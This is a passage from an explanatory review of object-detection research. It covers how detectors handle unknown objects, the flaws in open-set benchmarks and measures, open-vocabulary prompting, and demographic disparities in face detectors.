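The two detectors have nearly the same recall, but OpenDet's unknown average precision is five times that of OW-DETR++. OW-DETR++ scores higher on the new measures. Ammar and colleagues say OpenDet's AP-all is low because it tends to draw two boxes around one unknown object, one labelled as a known class and one as unknown. They conclude that OpenDet suits users who need unknown objects labelled as such, and that OW-DETR++ suits those who mainly need accurate boxes. They designed both OW-DETR++ and the measures on which it scores higher, so an independent test would be useful.

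Some labels that A-OSE counts as errors are correct in ordinary English. CEA's *OSOD benchmark* (2024), the French research organisation's page for these tests, lists "bird" as a known class and eagles, owls and penguins as unknown ones. A-OSE counts an error when a detector labels an eagle "bird", a castle "building" or a goldfish "fish". AP-sc accepts these labels. It also accepts a butterfly labelled "bird", because the list puts butterflies and dragonflies in the bird super-class.

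### Known objects in images meant to contain none

FPR95 and AUROC depend on the test images containing no known objects. If an image does contain a known object, such as a person, and the detector correctly reports it, the evaluator records an error. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption for the benchmark used in most work with these two measures. That benchmark trains detectors on either PASCAL VOC or BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, and takes its unknown objects from subsets of COCO and OpenImages.

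The researchers found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables, and 4 with other known classes. "Dining table" is a VOC class, but the labels in many of those images covered only the cutlery, glasses and food. Searching the labels with software therefore misses some of these images, so the researchers had to check the images by eye.

A larger problem was that many images produced no detections at all. Montoya and colleagues set the confidence threshold to the value that gave the best mAP on known classes, as is common, and counted the images in which no box passed it:

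| Detector | Training data | No detection, OpenImages | No detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 27.4% | 35.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100k | 59.2% | 45.3% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | PASCAL VOC | 24.1% | 32.6% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | BDD100k | 53.7% | 40.4% |

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) is a training method meant to help a detector separate known from unknown objects. In the worst case, the published FPR95 and AUROC values for VOS are based on only about 40% of the images. The detector detected nothing in the rest, and neither measure penalized it for this.

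Montoya and colleagues removed the contaminated images, added new ones, and checked each by hand, producing a benchmark of 7,767 images. For VOC-trained detectors, they split the images by how closely the unknown objects resemble known ones. The "near" images contain, for example, zebras (near to horses), foxes and bears (dogs), leopards (cats) and laptops (televisions). The "far" images contain none of the near categories. Detectors trained on BDD100k have a single group, "farther", because COCO and OpenImages pictures are less similar to driving scenes than to VOC, as measured by CLIP image embeddings. The near list also includes spoons, apples and carrots, which count as near to "dining table" because they are often found on one, not because they look like one.

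### Results for near, far and farther objects

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer designed for speed, with up to a dozen ways to compute the second score. The table gives results for the simplest method, which relabels a detection "unknown" if its highest class probability is too low. Each cell shows the normalised open-set error (the share of unknown objects labelled as a known class), then unknown recall.

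| Unknown objects | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 33.5% / 10.2% | 32.3% / 11.0% | 2.9% / 20.8% |
| COCO, far | 15.2% / 5.2% | 18.7% / 5.7% | 2.3% / 5.1% |
| OpenImages, near | 28.4% / 6.1% | 26.2% / 7.6% | 24.6% / 6.9% |
| OpenImages, far | 9.7% / 2.9% | 13.8% / 3.1% | 10.8% / 5.3% |
| COCO, farther | 3.3% / 1.9% | 4.6% / 1.0% | 15.4% / 11.8% |
| OpenImages, farther | 2.4% / 1.7% | 4.0% / 1.2% | 7.2% / 10.1% |

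Most unknown objects appear in neither figure, because the detectors ignored them. Faster R-CNN ignored about 56% of the near objects from COCO and 80% of the far ones. A better second score hardly reduces the share of objects ignored. GEN, which uses all the class probabilities, raised the share of near COCO objects that Faster R-CNN recognised as unknown from 10.2% to 26.1%, but almost all of the gain came from objects the detector would otherwise have mislabelled.

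In both COCO and OpenImages, all three detectors were more likely to mislabel near objects than far ones, and also more likely to recognise them as unknown. This is the study's best-supported result, because only the unknown objects change within each comparison. In image classification, near categories are usually harder. Montoya and colleagues suggest that detection differs because a detector has to find an object before it can classify it, and resemblance to a known class helps it find the object.

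The comparison with "farther" objects is weaker because those detectors were trained on different images and classes, so distance is not the only difference. Montoya and colleagues report that, averaged over the three architectures, detectors are less likely to confuse farther objects with known ones and more likely to ignore them. RT-DETR does not fit this pattern in the table. It mislabelled more of the farther COCO objects than of the near ones, and it recognised about twice as many farther objects as far ones in both datasets.

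RT-DETR's low error on COCO is also likely due to its training data rather than its design. The researchers started from a version already trained on COCO, where zebras, bears and laptops are labelled classes. They also took many of the added test images from COCO's training set, so the "unknown" objects were familiar to this detector. On near objects, its error was 2.9% for COCO but 24.6% for OpenImages, while the other two detectors had slightly higher errors on COCO than on OpenImages. YOLOv8 was the "nano" version, the smallest in its family. The table therefore can't show which architecture handles unknown objects best.

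The best second score also varied with the architecture. GEN recognised 26.1% of the near COCO objects with Faster R-CNN, 16.5% with YOLOv8 and 0.0% with RT-DETR. Montoya and colleagues found no method that was best throughout.

AUROC made performance on unknown objects look much better than recall did. For the Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes, a method based on the detector's internal features reached an AUROC of 97.7% and an FPR95 of 8.6% on OpenImages, but recognised 3.4% of the unknown objects. The two measures also moved in opposite directions as objects became less familiar. With the simplest method, Faster R-CNN's AUROC on COCO rose from 73.8% for near objects to 77.3% for far and 80.0% for farther ones, while its unknown recall fell from 10.2% to 5.2% and then 1.9%.

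The old measures are still somewhat informative. Over all methods, detectors and splits, they correlated with unknown recall, unknown average precision and normalised open-set error (absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70), but not with unknown precision. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure because the newer ones depend on complete labels. For example, if a detector correctly marks an unlabelled suitcase as "unknown", the box counts as an error in unknown precision.

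### Missing labels

Some objects remain unlabelled in the *FindMeIfYouCan* images, including the images taken from OpenImages. This also weakens the claim that OpenImagesRoad has no unknown objects in its training images, because that claim depends on the OpenImages labels being complete.

One way to avoid this problem is to use images in which every object is labelled. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) does this with GraspNet-1Billion, a dataset made for robots that pick up objects. Labelling everything is much easier for a few items on a table than for a street scene.

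Liang and colleagues instead relabelled pictures from COCO to create COCO-OOD, with 504 images that contain only unknown objects, and COCO-Mixed, with 897 images that contain both known and unknown objects. Objects count as unknown if they are outside the 20 VOC classes. COCO-Mixed has an average of 2.82 unknown objects per image, or about 2,530 in all.

Zhang and colleagues count only 433 unknown objects in the same COCO-Mixed images. They use the same labels but treat all 80 COCO classes as known, which moves about 2,100 objects from unknown to known. By their count, COCO-OOD contains 1,222 known objects and 431 unknown ones, although Liang and colleagues built it to contain no known objects. A COCO-Mixed score therefore means little without the list of known classes.

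Zhang and colleagues also found many unlabelled objects, such as a group of traffic cones. For their own dataset, COCO-Open, they added the missing labels by hand, and a second annotator independently checked the work. They removed images with no clearly correct labelling. In a picture of soup, for instance, it is unclear whether each piece of vegetable is an object, and in another picture the supposed cat might be a fur coat. COCO-Open has 890 images, with 4,943 known objects and 1,853 unknown ones, over four times as many unknown objects as COCO-Mixed under the same definition.

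The added labels changed the results of four existing detectors, all built on the same transformer and trained on COCO:

| Detector | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open | A-OSE, COCO-Mixed | A-OSE, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 1,296 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 770 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 326 | 881 |

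Every detector found a smaller share of the unknown objects once the labels were more complete. Detectors probably tend to miss the same objects that earlier annotators overlooked, so incomplete labels make recall look too high. With the more complete labels, HYP-OW no longer led PROB on recall, but it still led on A-OSE.

For OW-DETR, the absolute open-set error (A-OSE) roughly tripled, from 1,296 to 3,755, but the errors per unknown object fell from 3.0 to 2.0 because the number of labelled unknown objects more than quadrupled. Since these rates are above one, A-OSE as Zhang and colleagues compute it must count boxes rather than objects, as a detector can put several wrong labels on one object. The normalised error of Montoya and colleagues counts each object once, so it gives a share of unknown objects, but dividing A-OSE by the number of objects does not.

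Adding more classes does not help if the labels for each class are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues ran the same detectors on LVIS, which has many more classes than COCO but leaves many objects of those classes unlabelled. Even mAP on known classes fell to between 24% and 27%, from between 46% and 50% on COCO-Open, which they attribute to the labels and not to harder images. A-OSE and WI also disagreed sharply on LVIS. CAT had a much higher A-OSE than HYP-OW (25,560 against 6,348) but a lower WI (8.05% against 9.73%). This could happen if CAT makes many low-scoring mistakes, because WI leaves out mistakes that score below the threshold for 0.8 recall. However, some of the difference may come from correct detections that were counted as errors because the objects were unlabelled.

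## Do detectors built to handle unknown objects do better?

Detectors built for unknown objects beat ordinary ones on most tests, but they usually reduce one of the two failures, mislabeling unknown objects and missing them, more than the other. Some mislabel fewer unknown objects without finding many more. Others find many more, partly because they output more "unknown" boxes.

### Scoring a finished detector

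The easiest remedy is to raise the confidence threshold, which helps a surprising amount. On the mixture with 20 non-VOC classes, Faster R-CNN with a threshold of 0.1 had an absolute open-set error (A-OSE) of 11,941, close to the 11,286 of OpenDet, which Han and colleagues designed for unknown objects. Across six such mixtures, raising the threshold alone achieved 68 to 83% of OpenDet's reduction in A-OSE.

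Using a score threshold to delete low-scoring boxes did not improve wilderness impact (WI), which went from 18.4% to 18.8%, compared with 15.0% for OpenDet. WI already excludes low-scoring boxes, so deleting them changes little. A threshold also can't mark anything as unknown.

NAN-SPOT, which Zhang and colleagues published with the COCO-Open dataset, adds a score to a trained Deformable DETR. The detector's last layer represents each box as a list of numbers. The negative-aware norm (NAN) is the sum of their absolute values divided by how many of them are positive. For the list (2, 1, −1, 0), the NAN is 4/2 = 2. In image classification, a high NAN usually indicates a familiar image. The researchers asked whether, in detection, it indicates an object of any kind.

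NAN only weakly separates unknown objects from background. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the scores of the two groups were 0.126 apart for the ordinary confidence score and 0.195 apart for NAN, which also runs high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the edge of the image. NAN-SPOT therefore feeds NAN, the confidence score and three facts about the box's size and position into a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The combined score raised the distance to 0.538. NAN-SPOT keeps the known label of a box with a high confidence score, and labels a box "unknown" if its confidence is low but its combined score is high.

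On COCO-Open, NAN-SPOT recalled 39.2% of unknown objects, compared with 37.6% for PROB, the best of four earlier detectors. Its A-OSE was 308, compared with 881 for HYP-OW, the next best. Its mAP on known classes was 49.3%, 0.6 points below the highest. NAN-SPOT's random forest took about a minute to train, while the four earlier detectors took 140 to 476 GPU-hours.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the random forest learned from about 400 images with labelled unknown objects, while the other detectors had no such labels. About 100 more of these images were used to set the confidence threshold at 0.25. This threshold may also explain part of the low A-OSE, because a box that scores below it cannot count as a mislabelled object. NAN itself contributes little, since unknown recall without it was 37.4%, about the same as PROB's. The result is better evidence for the value of a few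 hundred labelled unknown objects than for the value of NAN.

### Compacting the known classes

OpenDet (2022) trains Faster R-CNN to group each known class into a small, dense part of the feature space. If cows are grouped this way, an unknown object such as an elephant is less likely to land among them. OpenDet converts each training box into 128 numbers and stores varied past examples of every known class. It adds a training loss that falls as a box moves closer to the examples of its own class and further from those of other classes.

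OpenDet also needs an "unknown" output but has no unknown objects to learn from, so it trains "unknown" to get the second-highest score on known objects. Suppose a training horse gets a raw score of 5 for "horse", 2 for "unknown", and 1 each for "cow" and background. The method leaves out the correct class and applies softmax to the rest, which gives "unknown" a probability of e² / (e² + e + e), or 0.58. The loss is −log 0.58, so training raises the "unknown" score. If a zebra later gets a lower "horse" score than a real horse does, "unknown" can become the highest-scoring class.

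To protect accuracy on real horses, OpenDet applies this loss only to the boxes with the least certain predictions. It also multiplies the loss by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct class, so a confident detection contributes almost nothing. OpenDet's mAP on the ordinary VOC test was 80.0%, nearly the same as Faster R-CNN's 80.1%, and A-OSE fell by 25 to 34% across the six mixtures.

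VOS, the outlier synthesis method, is also meant to separate known objects from unknown ones. It samples artificial feature vectors from the sparse edges of each known class and trains the detector to treat them as unfamiliar.

OCSI-Net extends OpenDet. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, start from the observation that detectors often put several boxes on one object and label some of them as a known class and others "unknown". Their detector makes one decision per region:

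1. It links any two boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6 and treats each linked group as one region.
2. It cuts the region out of the image, blanks everything outside the boxes, and passes the result to DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder.
3. A small classifier, trained only on known classes, gives the region a score for each class. The detector adds up the exponentials of these scores and takes the logarithm. If the result is below a threshold, the region is unknown.
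4. It deletes every box whose label contradicts that decision.

These steps can't find an object that has no box. A second change affects how the detector learns the "unknown" output. Boxes that overlap an object only moderately (an IoU of 0.3 to 0.6) get 2.2 times the usual weight, because small shifts in such boxes most easily flip the label.

The table shows average precision on known and then unknown classes. All unknown classes belong to the same super-class as the known ones.

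| Detector | Animals | Vehicles | Bird species | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 37.6 / 15.6 | 33.7 / 0.3 | 53.2 / 19.8 | 41.2 / 0.4 |
| VOS | 39.5 / 16.0 | 40.9 / 9.1 | 59.4 / 8.7 | 49.1 / 4.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.8 / 35.3 | 39.9 / 17.0 | 62.2 / 24.2 | 50.0 / 3.1 |
| OpenDet | 36.9 / 33.0 | 38.7 / 14.4 | 63.3 / 27.0 | 51.8 / 9.9 |
| OCSI-Net | 42.2 / 38.6 | 42.5 / 19.8 | 63.4 / 40.5 | 51.3 / 13.0 |

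OCSI-Net has a higher average precision on unknown objects than OpenDet on all four test sets, and its score on known classes is at most half a point lower. The harmonic mean of the known and unknown scores, averaged over the test sets, is 34.1 for OCSI-Net and 27.3 for OpenDet. Plain Faster R-CNN again does better than several specialised methods.

Some of the gain may come from DINOv3, whose training images may well have included the "unknown" birds, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests on bird species, the change in training weights alone, without any extra encoder, raised average precision on unknown birds from 27.0% to 35.3%. Adding the region step raised it to 40.5% with DINOv3, but only to about 36% with ResNet-50, an older and weaker encoder, so most of the step's benefit depends on the quality of the encoder. The region step is also likely to do worst in crowds, where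 boxes on neighbouring objects can join into one region and get the same wrong decision.

### Training a detector to label objects "unknown"

Joseph and colleagues introduced ORE in 2021 to stop detectors from learning to ignore unlabelled objects. During training, ORE applies the label "unknown" to regions that its proposal stage scores highly but that match no labelled object. Joseph and colleagues also introduced "open-world" detection, in which annotators later label some of the unknown classes and the detector learns them without forgetting the old ones. Han and colleagues object that ORE needs labelled unknown objects to set up the score that separates known from unknown.

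Later detectors mostly changed how they guess which regions contain objects. OW-DETR picks regions that strongly activate the underlying image network. PROB drops the guessed labels and learns what the features of labelled objects have in common across classes. RandBox trains on randomly placed boxes, because a learned proposal stage tends to pick objects that resemble the known classes.

NEST builds on RandBox and comes from the same Munich group as NAN-SPOT. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, compare it with earlier detectors on the standard benchmark, where the 20 VOC classes are known and COCO's other 60 are unknown:

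| Detector | Known mAP | Unknown recall | A-OSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 59.2% | 7.5% | 10,240 |
| RandBox | 61.8% | 10.6% | 4,498 |
| PROB | 59.5% | 19.4% | 5,195 |
| HYP-OW | 59.4% | 23.5% | 11,275 |
| PROB with OWOBJ | 61.4% | 23.6% | 3,102 |
| NEST | 62.4% | 43.5% | 4,376 |

A detector that finds more unknown objects does not necessarily mislabel fewer of them. HYP-OW found three times as large a share of unknown objects as OW-DETR but also mislabelled more of them as known classes (a higher A-OSE). NEST found nearly twice as many as PROB with OWOBJ, an add-on for estimating objectness, and also had a higher A-OSE.

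The work traces what happened to each of the 15,704 unknown objects in the test. A version of the detector with outputs for known classes only put at least one box on 67.3% of them and gave all of those objects a known label. For example, it labeled two-thirds of the trucks as cars.

The researchers then added an output for "not known", trained on everything outside the 20 classes, including background. Mislabelled objects fell to 0.4%, but the detector still found only 0.5% of the unknown objects. It had located and correctly labelled another 61.1%, but discarded them because it keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and background boxes filled those places. Background got higher "not known" scores than unknown objects did (a median of 0.84, against 0.69) because an unknown object can resemble a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, while a patch of sky resembles none.

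Reversing the ranking raised recall to 37.6%. NEST trains a small ranker to predict how well each box fits an object, using only boxes that overlap labelled objects. This raised recall to 43.5%. mAP on known classes was 62.4%, compared with 63.3% for the version with known classes only. Most of the unknown objects this detector seemed to miss were therefore lost when it chose which boxes to output.

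NEST also assigns each unknown object to a broader category, such as "animal" or "furniture", which could help a car predict whether an obstacle might move. With 60 known classes, it assigned the correct category to 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, or 26.7% of all unknown objects in the test.

### Why the number of boxes must be equal

Unknown recall doesn't penalize wrong boxes, so a detector that is allowed to output more boxes has an advantage. Most open-world detectors keep at most 100 boxes per image. The public code for one recent detector, CROWD, keeps up to 10,000, and the NEST paper excludes CROWD from its comparison for that reason.

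A shared limit of 100 boxes still doesn't make the comparison fair, because detectors divide it differently between known and unknown objects. To correct for this, the researchers retrained RandBox and its extension OrthogonalDet on a version of the benchmark that adds COCO classes in random order. Then, for each comparison, they kept only as many of NEST's top-ranked "unknown" boxes as the other detector produced.

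| Compared with | Known classes | "Unknown" boxes per image | Its recall | NEST, same number | NEST, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandBox | 20 | 5.1 | 10.5% | 12.2% | 42.5% |
| RandBox | 40 | 7.9 | 9.7% | 12.4% | 33.1% |
| RandBox | 60 | 8.7 | 12.8% | 18.4% | 40.9% |
| OrthogonalDet | 20 | 12.1 | 14.4% | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| OrthogonalDet | 40 | 20.8 | 13.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| OrthogonalDet | 60 | 53.1 | 22.8% | 37.2% | 40.9% |

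When the detectors produce equal numbers of boxes, NEST's lead in the first row falls from 4 times to 1.2 times. Across all six rows, it recalls 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects. This is a real improvement, but far smaller than in the unmatched comparison. The matched test compares NEST with only two detectors, both closely related to it. Nobody has matched the number of boxes for the other detectors in the previous table, so their ranking by unknown recall is uncertain.

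### A list of prompts is still a closed list

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from large collections of images and text, and they can find many objects that a conventional detector misses. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested both types on unusual objects that an image generator had inserted into pictures of roads. Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector, had an area under the precision-recall curve of less than 2.5%, far below every open-vocabulary model. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary model, tended to miss objects in particular parts of the image.

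The prompts are still a fixed list, however, and the usual design, like CLIP, labels each image region with the most similar prompt. If the prompts are "bowl" and "cup" and the picture shows a vase, the detector may label it "bowl". *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an unknown object as one missing from the prompts, even if such objects appeared in the training data.

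One study tested seven open-vocabulary detectors from 2021 to 2023 on COCO. It ran each detector on every image twice, first with all 80 class names and then with only the names of classes absent from the image, so every detection in the second run was an error. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct detections from the first run, at most 22% of the remaining boxes were correct. With it set so that 95% of the remaining boxes were correct, every detector lost more than half of its correct detections.

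The raw error counts, which reach 1,485,600, are less informative. Two detectors share that maximum, which is exactly 300 errors per image across 4,952 images, so it probably reflects a limit on the number of boxes.

Two recent detectors, Grounding DINO-L and LLMDet-L, make the same mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, gave each detector eight COCO class names per image. Grounding DINO-L reported 52% of the objects from the other classes as one of the eight, and LLMDet-L reported 58%. These figures include any box that scored above 0.05, so a higher threshold would remove some of the errors.

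Shortening the list of names can also change which detector is more accurate. LLMDet-L was more accurate than WeDetect, a detector that processes the image independently of the prompts, with all 80 names but less accurate with eight.

### Do extra prompts help?

An obvious remedy is to give the detector more labels to choose from. Miller and colleagues added "negative" prompts, either random strings such as "braxl" or random vectors in place of text, and discarded any box that matched one of them best. Results varied widely:

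| Detector | Added prompts | Open-set errors, before → after | Known mAP, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 1,485,600 → 239,118 | 43.0% → 40.1% |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 1,485,600 → 1,088,725 | 46.4% → 47.3% |
| RegionCLIP | 5 random vectors | 493,949 → 5,062 | 44.6% → 27.0% |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 495,200 → 0 | 39.1% → 0.7% |

Detic made no errors in the last row because it detected almost nothing. ViLD made fewer errors, but its scores separated errors from correct detections less well. Only OV-DETR clearly benefited with just a modest downside. Using a whole dictionary as the list is not a safe alternative either, because in tests on image classifiers, longer lists of real class names lowered both ordinary accuracy and the ability to reject unknown classes.

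Naming additional objects helps a detector much more when those objects are in the picture. *The Cost of Omission* tested this by adding names while allowing the detector to report only the original eight classes. Adding names of objects in the image raised average precision at an IoU of 0.5 by 12.4 points for Grounding DINO-L and 11.0 for LLMDet-L. Adding as many names of absent objects raised it by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

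Including the word "vase" in the prompt helped even though "vase" was not an allowed answer. These detectors mix the prompts into the image features before they classify anything, so the word changes how they represent the vase. Removing an object's own name at one late stage of Grounding DINO-L made another label 15.8 percentage points more likely to take over the object than removing an absent object's name did.

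Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, found a similar effect in forest images. GLIP, which also mixes text into the image features, detected people with an average precision of 48.6% when prompted with "person" alone and 58.7% when prompted with "person" and "gloves". OWLv2, which processes text and image separately, stayed at 58.0% regardless of what else was in the prompt. That makes its results more predictable, but a vase can still match "bowl" better than anything else in the prompt.

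A user who doesn't know what is in the picture can't type the right names, so *The Cost of Omission* proposes NoM. An image model suggests eight names, and a filter drops any that are closely related to the user's classes, because a name like "locomotive" could lower the score of a real train. The detector uses the remaining names only as context. With eight user prompts, mislabelled objects fell from 52 to 11 per 100 for Grounding DINO-L and from 58 to 25 for LLMDet-L, and average precision rose by 7.9 and 5.7 points. When all 80 names were already on the list, NoM lowered average precision by 1.9 and 1.0 points.

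### When the prompted object is absent

A prompt can also name something that isn't in the image, in which case the detector should return no box. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested this with 452 pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a version with an essential part of an object edited out. It prompted OWLv2, YOLOE and Grounding DINO with the name of the part. No threshold on any detector's score reliably separated the edited images from the originals. The test is severe because the rest of the object remains and may suggest the missing part.

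Systems can also fail to recognise that a whole object is absent. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, studied robots that search their stored images for a requested object. Systems that searched by text or image similarity correctly returned nothing for at most 9% of absent objects. Adding a step that visually checks each candidate made the systems much better at recognising absence.

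SAM 3, a model from Meta that outlines every instance of a prompted concept, builds such a check into the detector. According to *SAM 3* (2025), a separate "presence" output estimates whether the concept appears in the image, and training always includes the correct answer for it. The model multiplies each object's score by this estimate. If a vase scores 0.9 for "bowl" but the presence score is 0.05, the final score is 0.045, and an ordinary threshold removes the box. Adding the presence output brought large gains, especially in deciding whether the concept was in the image. The presence score helps less when a real bowl stands next to the vase, because it is then rightly high and only a low score for the vase itself can rule the vase out.

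### Which failure does each approach reduce?

Thresholds and compact classes mainly reduce mislabelling, and they barely lower performance on known classes. Open-world training mainly reduces how many objects are ignored. The rows below come from different tests, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared.

| Approach | Mislabelled unknown objects | Ignored unknown objects | Effect on known classes |
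|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold on Faster R-CNN | A-OSE down 21–24% | No improvement possible | mAP down 0.1–0.5 points |
| OpenDet | A-OSE down 25–34% | No clear reduction | mAP almost unchanged |
| OCSI-Net, against OpenDet | Fewer contradictory labels; A-OSE not reported | Unknown average precision up 3–14 points, but the region step adds no boxes | From 0.5 points lower to 5.3 higher |
| NAN-SPOT, against the best earlier detector | A-OSE down 65% | Recall up 1.6 points | mAP down 0.6 points |
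| NEST, against RandBox and OrthogonalDet | A-OSE lower in most tests | Recall 1.2–1.6 times as high with equal boxes | From 1.3 points lower to 2.2 higher |
| NoM on Grounding DINO-L | Down from 52 to 11 per 100 | Not measured | Up 7.9 points with 8 prompts, down 1.9 with 80 |

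## Which people do face and person detectors miss?

The fourth pedestrian in the street example got no box. If a face detector misses her face too, every later step fails, because recognition software processes only the faces the detector finds.

A face that the detector misses may leave no record. Suppose a street camera detects 95% of the faces in group A and 80% of those in group B, and the recognition software then identifies 98% of the enrolled people whose faces it receives. The whole system identifies about 93% of enrolled people from group A and 78% from group B. An operator who checks only the saved faces would see 98% for both groups. To find the difference, the operator needs a separate record of who walked past the camera.

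### Two kiosks for travellers

A miss is easier to notice at a kiosk, because the person is standing in front of the camera and staff then have to check their identity by hand. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two kiosks for processing travellers, both already in limited use. Each of 624 volunteers used both kiosks. System A failed to obtain a usable picture of 2 people (0.3%), and System B failed for 44 (7.1%).

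A kiosk can also reject a picture for poor quality, so the researchers tested detection separately. They ran three freely available detectors on System A's pictures and on posed photographs of the same volunteers, taken against a grey background without glasses or head coverings. The table shows the share of faces each detector missed.

| Detector | Posed photographs | Kiosk pictures |
|---|---|---|
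| OpenCV (Haar cascade) | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

System B used OpenCV's Haar cascades, an older method that looks for fixed patterns of light and dark rectangles. It failed about as often as the same method did on the other kiosk's pictures, which suggests that the detector caused most of the failures. The neural network's files date from 2018 or earlier, so a developer could have avoided these failures without a recent model. A detector that finds every face in 622 pictures could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.5%. A test on posed photographs alone would have shown almost no difference between the three.

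The researchers measured each volunteer's skin lightness with a colour meter and fitted a logistic model to the misses. For the OpenCV detector, the log odds of a miss are −4.00 − 1.00*z* + 1.46*h* + 2.00*g*, where *z* is skin lightness in standard deviations from the average, *h* is 1 for someone with a head covering, and *g* is 1 for someone with glasses. Without glasses or a head covering, the darkest-skinned volunteer (*z* = −2.87) would have a 24% chance of being missed, and the lightest-skinned volunteer (*z* = 1.89) would have a 0.3% chance.

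The 24% is an estimate for one end of the range, with a standard error of about 8 points. Glasses also raise the chance of a miss, from 1.8% to 11.9% for someone with average skin lightness. Self-reported race dropped out of the model because skin lightness predicted misses better. Cook and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is how skin lightness interacts with the camera's optics.

### Face detectors on degraded images

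*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) found that several companies' commercial face detectors missed darker-skinned faces more often and, to a lesser extent, older-looking ones. IBM's detector had the smallest skew, probably because IBM had improved it after an earlier audit.

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared how well three commercial services (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three academic models (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) detect faces in poor-quality images. They made 75 degraded versions of each of 66,662 photographs from four datasets, using 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions included noise, blur, artificial snow and heavy compression.

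None of the datasets included face locations, so the researchers treated each detector's output on the clean photograph as the correct answer and computed average precision on the degraded versions. This measures how much the corruption changes the output, not recall.

Suppose a detector sees 100 faces from group A and 100 from group B, each in its own photograph. It finds 95 of group A's faces in the clean photographs and 85 after blurring. For group B, it finds 70 in the clean photographs and 66 after blurring. Blurring changes the output for ten people in group A and only four in group B, so the detector seems more robust for group B, although it misses far more of that group's faces both before and after blurring.

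Four results stood out:

- The oldest group did worse than middle-aged people with every detector on every dataset.
- Darker-skinned people did worse with all six detectors, on the one dataset that recorded skin type.
- Masculine-presenting people did worse in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and feminine-presenting people in four.
- Dim light made the output less stable for every detector except YOLO5Face.

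The commercial services did not have consistently smaller disparities than the academic models, whose developers had made no special effort to treat groups equally.

The 2022 paper plots its effect sizes but does not list them. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) gives numbers for the three commercial services. It uses a simpler measure, which counts an error whenever the number of faces detected in a degraded image differs from the number detected in the clean version.

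| Comparison | Dataset | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Darker and lighter skin | Casual Conversations | 9.7% and 8.5% |
| Dim and bright light | Casual Conversations | 12.5% and 7.8% |
| Masculine and feminine | Casual Conversations | 9.6% and 8.9% |
| Masculine and feminine | Adience | 19.8% and 18.8% |
| Masculine and feminine | MIAP | 15.4% and 13.7% |
| Masculine and feminine | UTKFace | Both about 9.0% |

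The odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest on Adience, and 38% higher on MIAP. With millions of images, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so their size is more informative than their significance. Lighting made a difference of 4.7 points, and skin type 1.2 points. Some subgroups had larger gaps. Among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, the error rate was about a third higher for those with darker skin.

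The researchers drew boxes by hand on 772 images and found that errors in the face count correlated strongly (0.91) with precision, so the count is a reasonable substitute for properly marked faces in that respect. This check covers the images as a whole and does not establish that the detectors' output on clean images is equally reliable for every group. The averages also depend on the choice of corruptions. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, was the hardest type for all six detectors on two of the four datasets, but few fixed cameras would produce it.

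### Do face detectors miss more men or more women?

*Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) also found lower accuracy for men, this time by comparing the detectors' output with faces labeled in the images. All four detectors it tested on the F2LA dataset, including MTCNN, BlazeFace and RetinaFace, found women's faces more often than men's.

The paper's measure of disparity is the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies, which for two groups is half the gap between them. MTCNN's disparity of 6.34% between the sexes is therefore a gap of about 12.7 percentage points, and RetinaFace's 2.40% is a gap of 4.8 points. Disparities across skin tones ranged from 5.85% to 8.44% for three of the detectors.

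The test set had only 288 faces. If half of them were women's and a detector found about 90% of the faces, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points between the detection rates for men and women. MTCNN's gap is larger than that, but RetinaFace's is not. The agreement between four detectors is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all four were tested on the same faces. A few difficult photographs of men could lower every detector's rate for men.

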